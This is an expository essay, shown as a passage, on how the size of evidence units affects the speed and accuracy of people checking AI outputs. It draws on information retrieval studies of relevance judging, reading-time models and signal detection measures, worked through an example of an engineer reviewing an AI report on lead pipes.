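# Evidence granularity and the burden of checking AI outputs: what information retrieval research suggests

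## What reviewers of AI output do, and how their performance is measured

Evidence granularity is the size of the pieces of source material that a person has in view when checking something. A fact-checker can work from a whole book or from the one relevant paragraph, and the choice affects how long the check takes and perhaps how many mistakes the checker misses. This has become a practical problem for people who check the output of AI systems, which can produce a long document or thousands of lines of code in minutes. Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search systems and their users, have worked on a similar problem for decades, measuring how fast and how well people judge documents, excerpts and sentences.

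Suppose a city water department asks an AI system whether to replace its old lead pipes faster. The system returns a 4,000-word report with 40 claims that could be checked against a source. The report cites ten sources, mostly technical studies, of about 10,000 words each. One claim is "Replacing the lead pipe cut lead in tap water by 40% within six months." An engineer at the department has an afternoon to decide whether the report can go to the city council. She is the reviewer, the person who decides whether an AI output, or part of it, is correct or acceptable.

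Whoever sets up her work chooses the size of two units. The output unit is the AI output she judges in one decision, which could be the whole report, a section or a single claim. The evidence unit is the source material she is given for that decision, which could be all ten studies, one study or a 100-word passage. "Granularity" can mean the size of either, and the two vary independently. The department could ask for one verdict on the whole report and attach a passage to every claim, or ask for 40 separate verdicts and provide ten full studies. If an experiment shrinks both units at once, researchers can't tell which change made the difference.

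The size of a piece of evidence is also separate from how well it fits the reviewer's question. Task-matched evidence is selected for the particular question the reviewer must answer, such as a passage picked because it bears on the 40% figure. The abstract of the same study may be just as short but not mention the six months.

The output unit also determines what counts as an error. Vivek Natarajan, who leads work on the research agent Co-Scientist, warns in Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) that a single hallucinated (made-up) claim on page 10 can invalidate an entire output. Whether it does depends on the claim. The council could accept a report with the wrong founding date for the water department, but probably not one with a wrong 40% figure. Still, if one wrong claim can make the report unacceptable, then a verdict of "acceptable" on the whole report combines 40 verdicts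 on individual claims.

### Why checking has become the slow step

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists about how AI had affected their work. The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average, but also a backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial time spent verifying AI outputs. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, gives figures from Codreanu for this checking time. Of the scientists who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of that time checking AI outputs, and 46% spend more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours a week, a quarter is an hour and 45 minutes.

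Hall notes that frequent AI users may be over-represented in these numbers, because the researchers recruited participants through online panels. About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, but those stages include physical experiments and data collection as well as reading, and only the reading could be sped up by changing how passages are arranged on a screen.

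In software the growth is steeper. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, filed its prospectus for selling shares to the public, *Form S-1* (2026), on October 26. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, reports from the filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. The average engineer's daily contribution in the third quarter was more than 45 times that of 2024, and engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line. The 45-fold figure is hard to interpret because the prospectus does not define a "contribution", which could be a line or a whole set of changes. But since the working day has not grown 45-fold, either each line gets a small fraction of the human attention it used to get, or a lot of code gets none.

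In *When AI builds itself*, an essay from earlier in 2026, Anthropic had warned that if people can't review code as quickly as Claude generates it, human review will become the bottleneck to AI development. Its engineers were then merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, a figure that Anthropic says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. An automated Claude reviewer was already reading every proposed change before it was merged. When the company looked back at earlier incidents on claude.ai, it found that this reviewer would have detected about one in three of the bugs that caused them. Engineers had already missed those bugs, so about two thirds of them would have got past both the engineers and the automated reviewer.

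Epoch AI's survey *One in five workers delegate work to AI* found that workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with only minor edits, and heavily reworked or mostly redid 5%. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists using ChatGPT. The scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking for clarification, a check or a revision, and did so more often when the request took more scientific expertise. These figures don't show whether people accepted the right outputs. A worker who leaves an output unchanged may have checked it and found it correct, or may have accepted it unchecked, whether or not it was correct. Chat logs also miss checks made elsewhere, such as a scientist opening the cited paper in another window.

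Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, observed 16 academic researchers for half an hour each as they worked on tasks they had already planned to do with an AI system. The main obstacles were that the tools often left it unclear which sources lay behind an answer, and that answers did not always match the sources they cited. ChatGPT and Perplexity listed more sources than their answers referred to in the text. The water department's engineer would have to work out which of the ten studies is meant to support the 40% claim before she could compare the two.

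Programmers who supervise AI agents (systems that plan and act on their own) have similar trouble. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one company. Besides reviewing the agent's work afterward, the developers set limits beforehand, planned with the agent and watched it run. They settled for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

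### What information retrieval measures

A search system takes a question and a collection of documents and returns the documents that seem to bear on the question. To compare two systems, researchers need to know which documents the systems should have returned, so they ask people for relevance judgements. A relevance judgement is a person's decision about whether a document or excerpt bears on a stated information need. A test collection consists of a fixed set of documents, a list of written information needs and the judgements that link them, and anyone can use it to score a new search system.

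The design goes back to experiments that the librarian Cyril Cleverdon ran at Cranfield in England in the 1960s. Since 1992 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has organised a yearly evaluation, the Text REtrieval Conference, along the same lines. Large test collections need many thousands of judgements, and judges cost money. Researchers therefore had a reason to study how long judges take, how often they disagree, and whether they could do the job from less text.

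Recall and precision measure how well a search performed. Suppose a water department's archive holds 50 documents about replacing lead pipes, and a search for them returns 40 documents, 30 of which are relevant. Recall is the share of the relevant documents that the search found, here 30 of 50, or 60%. Precision is the share of the returned documents that are relevant, here 30 of 40, or 75%. It's easy to get high recall or high precision by giving up the other. For example, a search that returns the entire archive has 100% recall but very low precision.

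Recall and precision can also measure a reviewer's performance, if we treat reviewing as a search for errors in the report. Recall is the share of wrong claims that the reviewer flags. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are wrong.

### Relevance and correctness

The measures used in information retrieval transfer easily to the review of AI output. The findings about people transfer less easily, because a relevance judge decides whether a text is about a topic, while a reviewer has to decide whether it shows a claim to be true.

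The study behind the 40% claim might report that lead levels fell by 40% within six months in houses where the crew replaced the whole pipe, but did not fall where the crew replaced only the part under the street. A relevance judge can see at a glance that this passage is relevant, because it is about lead, pipes and tap water. A passage that contradicted the claim would be just as relevant. The reviewer has to notice that the result depends on replacing the whole pipe, see that the claim omits this condition, and decide that the claim is too broad. Nearly every word of the claim appears in the passage, which helps the relevance judge but may mislead the reviewer.

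A reviewer also needs context that a relevance judge doesn't. Suppose the result about partial replacement is three pages after the passage the reviewer gets. The passage is still relevant, so a relevance judge loses nothing by not seeing the rest, but to the reviewer it appears to confirm a claim that the full study does not support. Or suppose the passage doesn't mention the six months. A relevance judge can mark it and move on, but the reviewer doesn't know whether the claim is unsupported or the support is somewhere else in 10,000 words.

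Reviewers also judge whether a source is credible. Visani Scozzi and colleagues studied the checks made by the 16 researchers in their study, and distinguished checking whether an answer fitted the prompt, checking claims against sources, and assessing how credible the references were. They later split source checks into whether a source is authentic and whether it has authority. Of all these checks, only judging whether the answer fits the prompt looks much like a relevance judgement.

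Applying results from information retrieval to the checking of AI output requires an argument or a test. There is a fairly good argument that findings about time apply, since a shorter text takes less time to read whatever the question is. The argument for accuracy is weak. Even if judges can recognise a relevant document as well from an excerpt as from the full text, reviewers may not be able to recognise a false claim from an excerpt, and only experiments on AI answers can settle whether they can.

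### Scoring a reviewer

A reviewer either flags a claim or lets it pass, and the claim is either right or wrong, so each decision has four possible outcomes. Two rates capture all four. The error detection rate, or recall, is the share of wrong claims that the reviewer flags. The false rejection rate is the share of correct claims that she flags. Researchers call it over-reliance when a person accepts wrong AI output, so every error a reviewer lets pass counts as over-reliance.

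Suppose the engineer checks 100 claims, of which 10 are wrong, so the prevalence of errors (their share of the queue) is 10%. She flags 7 of the 10 wrong claims and 9 of the 90 correct ones, so her error detection rate is 70% and her false rejection rate is 10%.

Is she good at telling right claims from wrong ones, or just quick to flag? Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s for radar and hearing, separates the two. The theory supposes that every claim arouses some amount of suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong claims arouse more on average, but the amounts vary, in two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The reviewer flags whatever exceeds her personal cutoff. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations:

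d′ = z(error detection rate) − z(false rejection rate)

Here z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A share of 50% gives 0, a share of 70% gives about 0.52 and a share of 10% gives about −1.28. The engineer's d′ is therefore 0.52 + 1.28, or about 1.8. Someone who flagged claims by coin toss would have a d′ of about 0.

The response criterion is the reviewer's general readiness to accept or reject, whatever the evidence, and corresponds to where she sets her cutoff. A common measure is c, which is minus one half of the sum of the same two z values. For the engineer, c is about 0.38. A positive value means she is reluctant to flag, and a negative value means she flags readily.

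The table sets her beside three invented colleagues who check the same 100 claims.

| Reviewer | Wrong claims flagged (of 10) | Correct claims flagged (of 90) | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer | 7 | 9 | 88% | 1.8 | 0.38 |
| A suspicious colleague | 9 | 27 | 72% | 1.8 | −0.38 |
| A more discerning colleague | 9 | 9 | 90% | 2.6 | 0 |
| A colleague who flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 90% | – | – |

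Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, does badly here. The colleague who signs off on everything scores 90%, better than the engineer and level with the discerning colleague, who caught nine errors out of ten. Ninety of the claims were correct to begin with, so approving all of them is an easy way to be right. The rarer the errors, the worse this gets. (The last row has no d′ because z of zero is minus infinity. Researchers usually get round this by adding a small correction to the counts.)

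The suspicious colleague has the same d′ as the engineer but flags more readily. He catches two more errors than she does and raises 18 more false alarms, each of which somebody has to look into. A study that counted only caught errors would rank him as the better reviewer. If a new way of showing evidence made the engineer perform like him, it would have changed her criterion but not her ability to tell right from wrong. If it made her perform like the discerning colleague, it would have improved that ability. A change in criterion alone may still be worthwhile when a missed error does far more harm than a false alarm. If the new display halved her time and left her hit and false-alarm rates unchanged, the gain would be in speed, which d′ does not measure.

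These scores are rough because the queue contained only ten errors. The engineer's d′ would have been 2.1 if she had caught eight errors instead of seven, and 1.5 if she had caught six. An experiment needs many errors, many reviewers, or both to distinguish a difference of that size from chance.

A reviewer's detection and false alarm rates also apply only to the unit of output on which they were measured. Suppose the engineer again catches 70% of wrong claims and flags 10% of correct ones, this time in the lead pipe report, which at the same prevalence has 4 wrong claims among its 40. If her decisions are independent of each other, she will almost certainly flag at least one of the four, but her chance of catching all four is only about 24%. If the department sends back any report with a flag on it, she would also send back about 99% of reports in which all 40 claims are correct, because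 each claim carries a 10% chance of a false alarm. Under that rule, her verdicts on whole reports would be close to worthless, even though she is a decent reviewer of individual claims.

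## How reading time and information overload limit a reviewer

The calculation above treated the engineer's 70% detection rate as fixed, but it probably depends on how much she has to read for each decision and how much time she has to read it. Information overload researchers have studied the amount of reading, and search researchers have a simple model of reading time.

### The overload curve

According to a standard definition from Speier, Valacich and Vessey (1999), information overload occurs when the input to a system exceeds its capacity to process that input. Decision quality is usually described as following an upside-down U as information increases. At first, each relevant fact improves the decision, but past a certain load the person can't take everything in, and extra information makes the decision worse. *The Concept of Information Overload* (Eppler and Mengis, 2004) reviews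 30 years of this research from organisation science, marketing, accounting and information systems.

Some researchers treat the capacity as a limit on how many things a person can combine at once. Schick and colleagues proposed in 1990 that it is simply time, so overload occurs when processing takes longer than the time available. Their definition is easier to apply to the engineer, because it depends only on whether she can read her ten studies by the end of the afternoon.

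The curve goes back to an experiment that Streufert and Schroder published in 1965. Groups of players made decisions about the invasion of an island while receiving different amounts of information. As the amount of information increased, the number of decisions that built on one another rose and then fell. Groups of players who had scored high on a test of abstract thinking linked more of their decisions than groups of low scorers did, but both peaked at the same load. This is weaker support for the curve than it looks, because linked decisions are not necessarily good ones.

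Iselin separated three effects of information on decision quality in 1996. Relevant information reduces uncertainty, so it improves a decision until there is little left to learn. More items make the decision worse once the person reaches her capacity to process them. Irrelevant information makes it worse from the first item, because she has to filter it out. Nearly all of a 10,000-word study is irrelevant to the claim that new pipes cut lead by 40%. If Iselin is right, giving the engineer the full study does some harm well before she reaches her capacity.

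Much of the experimental evidence comes from accounting. In a typical study, people look at several financial figures for each of a set of firms and predict which firms will go bankrupt. People given more figures generally take longer and use a smaller share of them. The results for accuracy are less consistent. Casey found in 1980 that predictions improved when people received balance sheets and income statements as well as financial ratios, but that adding the notes to the accounts made no further difference. Belkaoui found that redundant figures improved accuracy, while Rakoto found that they reduced it.

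Speier and colleagues cite four accounting studies to support the claim that overload lowers decision quality, but the four show little loss of accuracy. Abdel-Khalik (1973) found that more detailed data made some decisions more accurate. Shields (1980) studied how people searched through the figures. Snowball (1980) measured how much people agreed with each other, and cutting their time had no statistically significant effect. Chewning and Harrell (1990) measured how people weighed the figures and whether they agreed, but the firms were invented, so there were no real bankruptcies to predict. Agreement is a reasonable substitute for accuracy when nobody knows the right answer, but reviewers can all miss the same error.

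A few of these experiments bear on granularity because they broke the same information into finer pieces. Neither Barefield nor Chervany and Dickson found a significant effect on decision quality. Otley and Dias found lower accuracy with the finer data, the reverse of Abdel-Khalik's result. So smaller pieces alone don't seem to help if the person still has to deal with all of them.

People are also bad at noticing their own overload. Chewning and Harrell found a group of participants who used fewer figures when given eight than when given six, and who did not realise it. The researchers selected this group by how many figures people used, so part of the drop may be chance. Stocks and Tuttle's participants believed they were using more of the information at high loads, but the share they used went down. Most studies that measured confidence found that it stayed the same. An engineer who feels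 fine after her sixth technical study may therefore be checking less well than she did at the first.

Performance very likely drops at some load, since nobody can absorb unlimited text. But these experiments don't show the load at which performance would peak for someone checking claims, and most of their participants were weighing a handful of numbers. Reading time is easier to quantify than overload.

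### A fixed cost plus a cost per word

The simplest model of the time for one decision is

t = a + bL

Here L is the number of words the person reads and b is the time per word. The fixed time a covers everything that doesn't depend on length, such as opening the item, understanding the question, deciding on a verdict and recording it.

Search researchers needed such a model because their usual scores ignored length. Precision counts a 10,000-word document and a 100-word document as one result each, although the long one can waste far more of the user's time. Smucker and Clarke (2012), in *Time-based calibration of effectiveness measures*, introduced a score called time-biased gain to deal with this. The calculation follows a user down a list of search results. She reads the summary of each result, opens some of the documents and saves those she thinks relevant. A relevant document adds less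 to the score the later she reaches it, because by then she may have given up:

time-biased gain = sum over all results of g × D(T)

For each result, g is the expected benefit, T is the time the user needs to reach it, and D(T) is the chance that the user is still searching at that time. In Smucker and Clarke's version, this chance halves every 224 seconds. Clarke (2013), in *Time-Biased Gain*, points out that the score has meaningful units, such as the number of relevant documents a user sees.

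To set the times, Smucker and Clarke used data from 48 people who had searched a collection of news articles. A summary took 4.4 seconds. A document of L words took

t = 7.8 + 0.018L seconds

A 1,000-word article therefore takes about 26 seconds, of which nearly 8 are fixed regardless of length. At 0.018 seconds a word, a judge gets through about 3,300 words a minute, while adults read English non-fiction silently at about 240. These judges were obviously skimming each article only until they could tell what it was about. The engineer won't reliably find the sentence about partial pipe replacement at that speed. The form of the equation may carry over to her work, but the value of b can't.

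Accounting for reading time changes which search results score best. In *Length Normalization in the Era of Neural Rankers*, Clarke (2019) tuned a standard ranking formula twice. One of its settings corrects for document length, from 0 (no correction) to 1 (full correction). The best value was 0.36, which favours long documents, when the formula was tuned on average precision, a common score that ignores length. It was 0.98, which nearly removes that preference, when the formula was tuned on time-biased gain, which accounts for reading time. On a second set of searches, the time-tuned version scored higher on time-biased gain (3.9 against 3.4) but lower on average precision (0.21 against 0.28). Each version scored higher on the measure it was tuned for, so this doesn't prove that users are better off. Clarke argues that newer search systems can compare a query with the text itself, and that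 they should return only the information a person needs.

### What longer documents do to judges

Villa and Halvey (2013), in *Is relevance hard work?*, tested how the length of a document affects the effort and accuracy of judging its relevance. They asked 49 volunteers to judge nine news articles each, one for each combination of three sizes (small, medium and large) and three degrees of relevance. The volunteers rated how demanding each judgement was, and the study measured accuracy against the test collection's official judgements.

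| Article size | Mean time | Accuracy | Relevant articles recognised | Irrelevant articles accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 63 s | 78% | 74% | 14% |
| Medium | 87 s | 75% | 74% | 24% |
| Large | 146 s | 79% | 78% | 18% |

In this study, volunteers took more than twice as long to judge long articles as short ones. They found the longer articles more mentally demanding and more frustrating, and felt more pressed for time. They also thought they had judged the longer articles less well, but the differences in accuracy were not significant.

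With about 147 judgements for each size, the study was too small to rule out a modest loss of accuracy. A real difference of five percentage points would probably have gone unnoticed. Sensitivity (d′), calculated from the table, is about 1.7 for the small and large sizes and 1.3 for the medium size, but the lower value results from only five more irrelevant articles being accepted at the medium size than at the small size.

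An article's relevance to the topic mattered more than its length. Accuracy was 81% for irrelevant articles and 83% for highly relevant ones, but only 68% for those in between, which the volunteers also found more mentally demanding. Many claims in an AI report will be similarly borderline, even if the extract is short, because the source is on the right subject and supports most of the claim but not all of it.

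Villa and Halvey's times also suggest that constants from one study may not apply to another. Smucker and Clarke's equation gives 63 seconds for an article of about 3,000 words, but Villa and Halvey's volunteers took that long on articles from the shortest third of their collection.

### The engineer's afternoon

For the engineer, suppose that b is a quarter of a second per word, or 240 words a minute. This is a generous speed for technical studies. Carver found that at 300 words a minute, only about 54% of readers showed that they understood a text at their reading level. The Association for Psychological Science's *So Much to Read, So Little Time*, a summary of a review by Rayner and colleagues, reports that there is no quick and easy way to read faster without understanding less.

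Her ten studies have 10,000 words each, so reading them all takes 417 minutes, or about seven hours, which is too long for an afternoon. If she reads only the 3,000 words in each study that describe the methods and results, she needs 125 minutes. If somebody instead gives her three 100-word passages for each of the 40 claims, she has 12,000 words to read, which takes 50 minutes.

Each decision also takes a fixed amount of time beyond the reading. If that time is 30 seconds, 40 decisions add 20 minutes, and the totals are 145 minutes with the 3,000-word sources and 70 minutes with the passages. If it is two minutes, because the department wants a written reason, the totals are 205 and 130 minutes. The passages save 75 minutes in both cases, but the saving drops from about half of the total to a little over a third.

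The fixed time per verdict, a, is also why units can be too small. If the reviewer reads L words at b per word and gives one verdict, she spends a + bL. If she splits the output into k units and gives a verdict on each, without reading any more words, she spends ka + bL, which is (k − 1)a longer. With 40 claims and 30 seconds per verdict, the added time is 19.5 minutes.

Splitting the report into separate verdicts is worthwhile if it lets the reviewer read much less. If a is the fixed time per verdict, reading 30,000 words and giving one verdict on the whole report takes 125 minutes plus a, while giving 40 verdicts based on passages takes 50 minutes plus 40a. The passages are faster as long as a is below 115 seconds. Splitting the claims further can erase that advantage. The 40% claim, for example, has three parts to check: that lead fell, by how much and over what period. Three verdicts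 per claim make 120 decisions, and at 30 seconds each, the 80 extra decisions add 40 minutes. If she also has to reread the claim's 300 words of passages for each part, she reads 24,000 extra words, which takes another 100 minutes. Checking the passages then takes longer than checking the full 3,000-word sources.

### When faster checking catches more errors

Suppose, using invented figures, that the engineer catches 70% of wrong claims when she works from the 3,000-word sources but only 50% when she works from passages. The better choice depends on whether she has time to check everything.

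Say she has a fixed time T, too short for all the claims. At t minutes per decision she makes T/t decisions. If a share p of the claims is wrong and she detects a share d of the wrong ones, she catches (T/t) × p × d errors. Passages are better when

(T / t_passage) × p × d_passage > (T / t_document) × p × d_document

T and p appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves the break-even rule:

d_passage / d_document > t_passage / t_document

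The engineer catches more wrong claims in the same time with passages than with longer sources if the ratio of her detection rates is higher than the ratio of her times per claim. She spends 1.75 minutes per claim with passages and about 3.6 minutes with the longer sources, a ratio of 0.48. She catches 50% of the wrong claims she checks with passages and 70% with the longer sources, a ratio of 0.71. This is well above 0.48, and passages would still be the better choice if she caught only 35% of the wrong claims she checked with them.

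If the reviewer has to check all 40 claims regardless of her speed, working faster no longer makes up for missing errors. Only the share of errors she misses affects how many she catches.

| | 3,000-word sources | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| Time for all 40 claims | 145 min | 70 min |
| Detection rate (invented) | 70% | 50% |
| Errors caught in one hour, at 10% prevalence | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Errors missed when she checks all 40 claims | 1.2 | 2.0 |

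The same passages are therefore better if the council wants an answer in an hour, but worse if she has the whole afternoon. In four hours she can check all 40 claims either way, so the 75 minutes she saves with passages help only if she uses that time, for example to read the sources behind the claims she is unsure about. At 12.5 minutes per 3,000 words, she could read six of the ten sources.

The rule assumes that the claims she checks within the hour are no more likely to be wrong than the rest. If she checked the riskiest claims first, the numbers for both methods would change.

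### Where the model goes wrong

The break-even rule leaves out false alarms, which can reverse the result. Suppose each flagged claim takes five minutes to follow up, whether or not the flag was right. Suppose also that the engineer wrongly flags 10% of correct claims with the longer sources but 30% with passages, because the supporting sentence is sometimes outside the passage. The average time per claim, including follow-up, then rises to about 4.4 minutes with the sources and 3.35 with passages. The ratio of times is now 0.76, higher than the 0.71 ratio of detection rates, so the longer sources are slightly better. The prevalence of errors also no longer cancels out, because it affects the number of flags.

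The 125-minute estimate is right only if the reviewer reads each source once and remembers it for every claim that cites it, about four claims per source. If she has to reread the source's 3,000 words for each claim, the reading takes 500 minutes. The actual time is probably between the two, and closer to 125 minutes if she checks the claims source by source.

In the model, a, b and the detection rate also stay constant all afternoon. Practice should help at first, because people in the accounting experiments generally got faster and more accurate as they repeated a task. Fatigue has the opposite effect. If her attention fades with time spent, the slower method suffers more, but if it fades with the number of verdicts, splitting 40 claims into 120 parts is the worse choice. Time pressure may also matter, although Rahbariasl (2018), in *The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts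 on Relevance Assessing Behavior*, found that time limits had little effect on the quality of relevance judgements.

The weakest assumption is that every word takes the same time to read. Jiang and Allan, in *Adaptive Effort for Search Evaluation Metrics*, found no correlation between a document's length and the time people spent on it (r = 0.02) in a study that used mostly web pages. They suspect that menus and other navigation text make it hard to tell how long the real content is. Relevance predicted time better, though still weakly (r = 0.27). After opening a page, people spent about 60 seconds on a highly relevant one and 21 seconds on an irrelevant one. A reviewer may similarly stop reading a useless passage after one line but spend minutes trying to understand a good one.

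People also read differently when a text gets long. *Less Is More*, a study of students using digital textbooks, found that in one computer science textbook, students read passages of up to 200 words at about 200 words a minute and passages of over 600 words at about 800. At those rates, a 200-word passage takes a minute and a 600-word passage takes 45 seconds, so the students spent less time on the longer text. In a more concise textbook, with passages under 250 words, they read at about 200 words a minute throughout. The two books differed in more than passage length, but the pattern looks a lot like skimming.

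People who skim miss important parts of a text as well as unimportant ones. Carver gave readers 100-word passages for different lengths of time and found that with less time they lost the main points and the details to about the same extent. Readers may also abandon a document that takes too much work. In *Relevance and Effort*, Yilmaz, Verma and colleagues attribute part of the mismatch between official relevance judgements and what real users click on and read to the effort of finding and understanding the information.

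The engineer would need 125 minutes to read her sources properly, but she may well spend only 60. Someone who only timed her would then conclude that passages save hardly any time, and would overlook that she detected fewer errors because she had not read the long sources properly.

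## Judging documents against the clock, from excerpts and from full texts

A reviewer's speed means little without a measure of accuracy, and search researchers have run several experiments that record both. Participants decide whether each newspaper article or business record is relevant to a topic, while the researchers vary the time allowed or the amount of text shown. Each decision covers one document, so showing less text makes the evidence unit smaller without changing the output unit.

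### Deadlines

Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016) found in *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments* that time limits improved people's judgements of documents. They hired workers on CrowdFlower, a website where people did small online tasks for pay, and had them judge documents under various time limits or none. They scored the workers by how well they agreed with expert assessors. Workers did best with 25 to 30 seconds per document.

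*Crowdsourcing Relevance*, Maddalena's doctoral thesis containing these experiments, suggests that too much time may encourage distraction or attract lazy workers. If so, the time limit kept workers focused or deterred those who wouldn't have paid attention. It probably wouldn't help in the same way with an engineer who has to defend her verdict in front of a city council. She could see what a document is about in 25 to 30 seconds, but she would need 75 seconds just to read three 100-word passages at 240 words a minute.

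Wang (2011), in *Accuracy, Agreement, Speed, and Perceived Difficulty of Users' Relevance Judgments for E-Discovery*, studied four law students and four library students doing e-discovery, the search through a company's electronic records for documents that bear on a lawsuit. Each student judged 100 documents on each of four topics, using tobacco company papers and emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. Working at their own pace, they judged between 13 and 83 documents an hour and took about two minutes per document on average.

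Speed was a poor guide to accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.39 across the 32 combinations of student and topic, so faster work was, if anything, slightly more accurate. But the correlation was −0.50 on one topic, 0.80 on another and about zero on the other two, and Wang did not consider the overall figure reliable. The students' own ratings of each judgement as easy, average or difficult were a better guide. Difficult judgements took longer and were significantly less accurate, but accuracy did not differ detectably between easy and average ones.

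We can't learn from these correlations how hurrying people affects their judgments, because the fast students may simply have been the better ones. Rahbariasl tested this by imposing different time limits on the same people. The 48 participants, nearly all of them students, each judged 120 newspaper articles, 20 on each of six topics. Half the articles on each topic were relevant. Every participant worked under limits of 15, 30 and 60 seconds, with full articles for three topics and one-paragraph excerpts for the other three. When the time ran out, the article disappeared and the participant had to decide.

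| Text and limit | Mean time | Accuracy | Relevant articles recognised | Irrelevant articles accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article, 15 s | 9.3 s | 69% | 64% | 30% | 1.01 |
| Full article, 30 s | 14.1 s | 70% | 63% | 26% | 1.16 |
| Full article, 60 s | 21.4 s | 72% | 62% | 22% | 1.27 |
| Excerpt, 15 s | 8.7 s | 72% | 71% | 31% | 1.24 |
| Excerpt, 30 s | 10.4 s | 71% | 66% | 27% | 1.21 |
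| Excerpt, 60 s | 12.7 s | 73% | 66% | 24% | 1.31 |

Averaged over excerpts and full texts, accuracy was 70% with a 15-second limit and 72% with a 60-second limit, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Rahbariasl concludes from this that time limits do little harm.

But the accuracy figures don't show how the kind of mistake people made changed. They accepted 30% of the irrelevant articles with 15 seconds and only 23% with 60 seconds, a highly significant drop. The share of relevant articles they recognised fell slightly, from 68% to 64%, which may be chance. So the extra time mostly helped people reject irrelevant articles. Some of those articles presumably contained the right words but didn't meet the topic's requirements. A reviewer has to notice the same sort of mismatch when a source almost supports a claim, so a tight deadline could be worse for her than the accuracy figures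 suggest.

Participants in the study also judged quickly when they had more time. With a full article and a 60-second limit, they took only 21 seconds on average, and they ran over the limit in just 39 of 960 judgements. In an earlier study by Smucker and Jethani on the same topics, participants took 27 seconds per article, reached 82% accuracy and accepted only 5% of the irrelevant articles. Those participants had passed a qualifying test and saw different articles, so time may not explain the difference in results. Still, it would be rash to conclude from Rahbariasl's results that careful reading is a waste of time.

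### A paragraph instead of the article

Long before this, in 1998, Tombros and Sanderson tested query-biased summaries, which consist of sentences selected because they match the searcher's query. *Evaluating Sentence-Level Relevance Feedback for High-Recall Information Retrieval* (Zhang, Cormack and colleagues, 2018) reports that people found more relevant documents and made fewer labelling errors with these summaries than with the usual search results of the time, which showed a document's title and opening sentences. Both displays were short, so the improvement probably came from matching the text to the query, which makes this an early result in favour of task-matched evidence.

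Sanderson then compared summaries with full texts. People took 24 seconds to judge a summary and 61 seconds to judge a full text, and were almost as accurate with the summary. SUMMAC, an evaluation of automatic summaries for the US government, had a similar result on news articles in the same year. Summaries as short as 17% of the full text let people decide almost twice as fast, without a significant loss of accuracy.

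Rahbariasl's excerpts saved less time than that, perhaps because participants were already rushing. They took 10.6 seconds to judge an article from an excerpt and 14.9 seconds from the full text. Accuracy did not differ significantly, at 72% with excerpts and 70% with full articles. Participants recognised more of the relevant articles with excerpts (68%) than with full articles (63%, p = 0.03), and accepted about the same share of irrelevant ones (27% with excerpts, 26% with full articles).

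The clearest effect of the excerpts was to make people readier to call an article relevant. The response criterion, c, fell from 0.18 with full articles to 0.05 with excerpts (p = 0.002), meaning that participants were somewhat reluctant to call an article relevant, but less so when they saw only an excerpt. (Rahbariasl describes these same people as liberal judges because the thesis's formula for c lacks the usual minus sign.) Sensitivity (d′), which measures how well people tell relevant from irrelevant articles, was 1.25 with excerpts and 1.15 with full articles, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.19).

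Rahbariasl's method of picking excerpts also has a problem. Software ranked the paragraphs of each article by estimated relevance, and it was trained on the official relevance labels, the same ones Rahbariasl used to score the participants. A real system wouldn't have those labels, so its excerpts would probably be worse.

Even with this help, the excerpts lowered accuracy on three of the six topics.

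| Topic | Accuracy with full articles | Accuracy with excerpts |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs in law enforcement | 63% | 80% |
| Ultraviolet damage to eyes | 63% | 73% |
| Railway accidents | 82% | 84% |
| Black bear attacks | 70% | 66% |
| Human smuggling | 73% | 66% |
| Radio waves and brain cancer | 70% | 62% |

The topic descriptions may explain this pattern. Any article that discusses the use of dogs by police counts as relevant, so one good paragraph is enough to judge it. A smuggling incident counts only if it involved ten or more people, and the number may be in a different paragraph from the smuggling. An article about radio waves has to contain evidence for or against a link between phones or radio towers and brain cancer, so a paragraph that mentions both may not be enough. Rahbariasl didn't test this idea, and with 20 articles per topic, a few badly chosen excerpts could have caused the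 drops. But if the pattern is real, it would probably also make claims harder to check from excerpts, because claims often come with conditions like these, such as the six months in the lead pipe example.

Rahbariasl's participants could not reliably tell which topics were hard. They were least accurate on the radio waves topic, yet only a quarter of them called it difficult, the same share as for railway accidents, where they were most accurate. Wang's students, however, could tell which of their individual judgements were unreliable.

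Accuracy depended much more on the type of article than on the length of the text. Rahbariasl grouped the articles by how highly a combination of search systems had ranked them. Among the articles ranked low, people judged 86% of the irrelevant ones correctly, but only 57% of the relevant ones. That gap is 29 percentage points, compared with two between excerpts and full articles.

Rahbariasl and Smucker published the work as *Time-Limits and Summaries for Faster Relevance Assessing* (2019), which had 60 participants and again found no significant effect of time limits or excerpts on quality. Participants found excerpts with a 60-second limit the easiest and most pleasant of the six conditions. That makes sense, since nobody in the thesis ran out of time in that condition.

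### An hour with 1.8 million articles

In Rahbariasl's study, everybody judged the same number of articles. Zhang (2019), in *Increasing the Efficiency of High-Recall Information Retrieval*, instead gave fifty participants an hour per task to find as many relevant articles as they could in a collection of 1.8 million from the *New York Times*. They used continuous active learning, in which software learns from each judgement which article to show next.

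In one version of the system, participants saw only the paragraph the software rated most relevant. In another, they could also click to open the full article. Two further versions added a search engine. Each participant used all four versions, on different topics. The software learned only from the topic's description and the participant's judgements, so unlike Rahbariasl's, it did not use the official labels.

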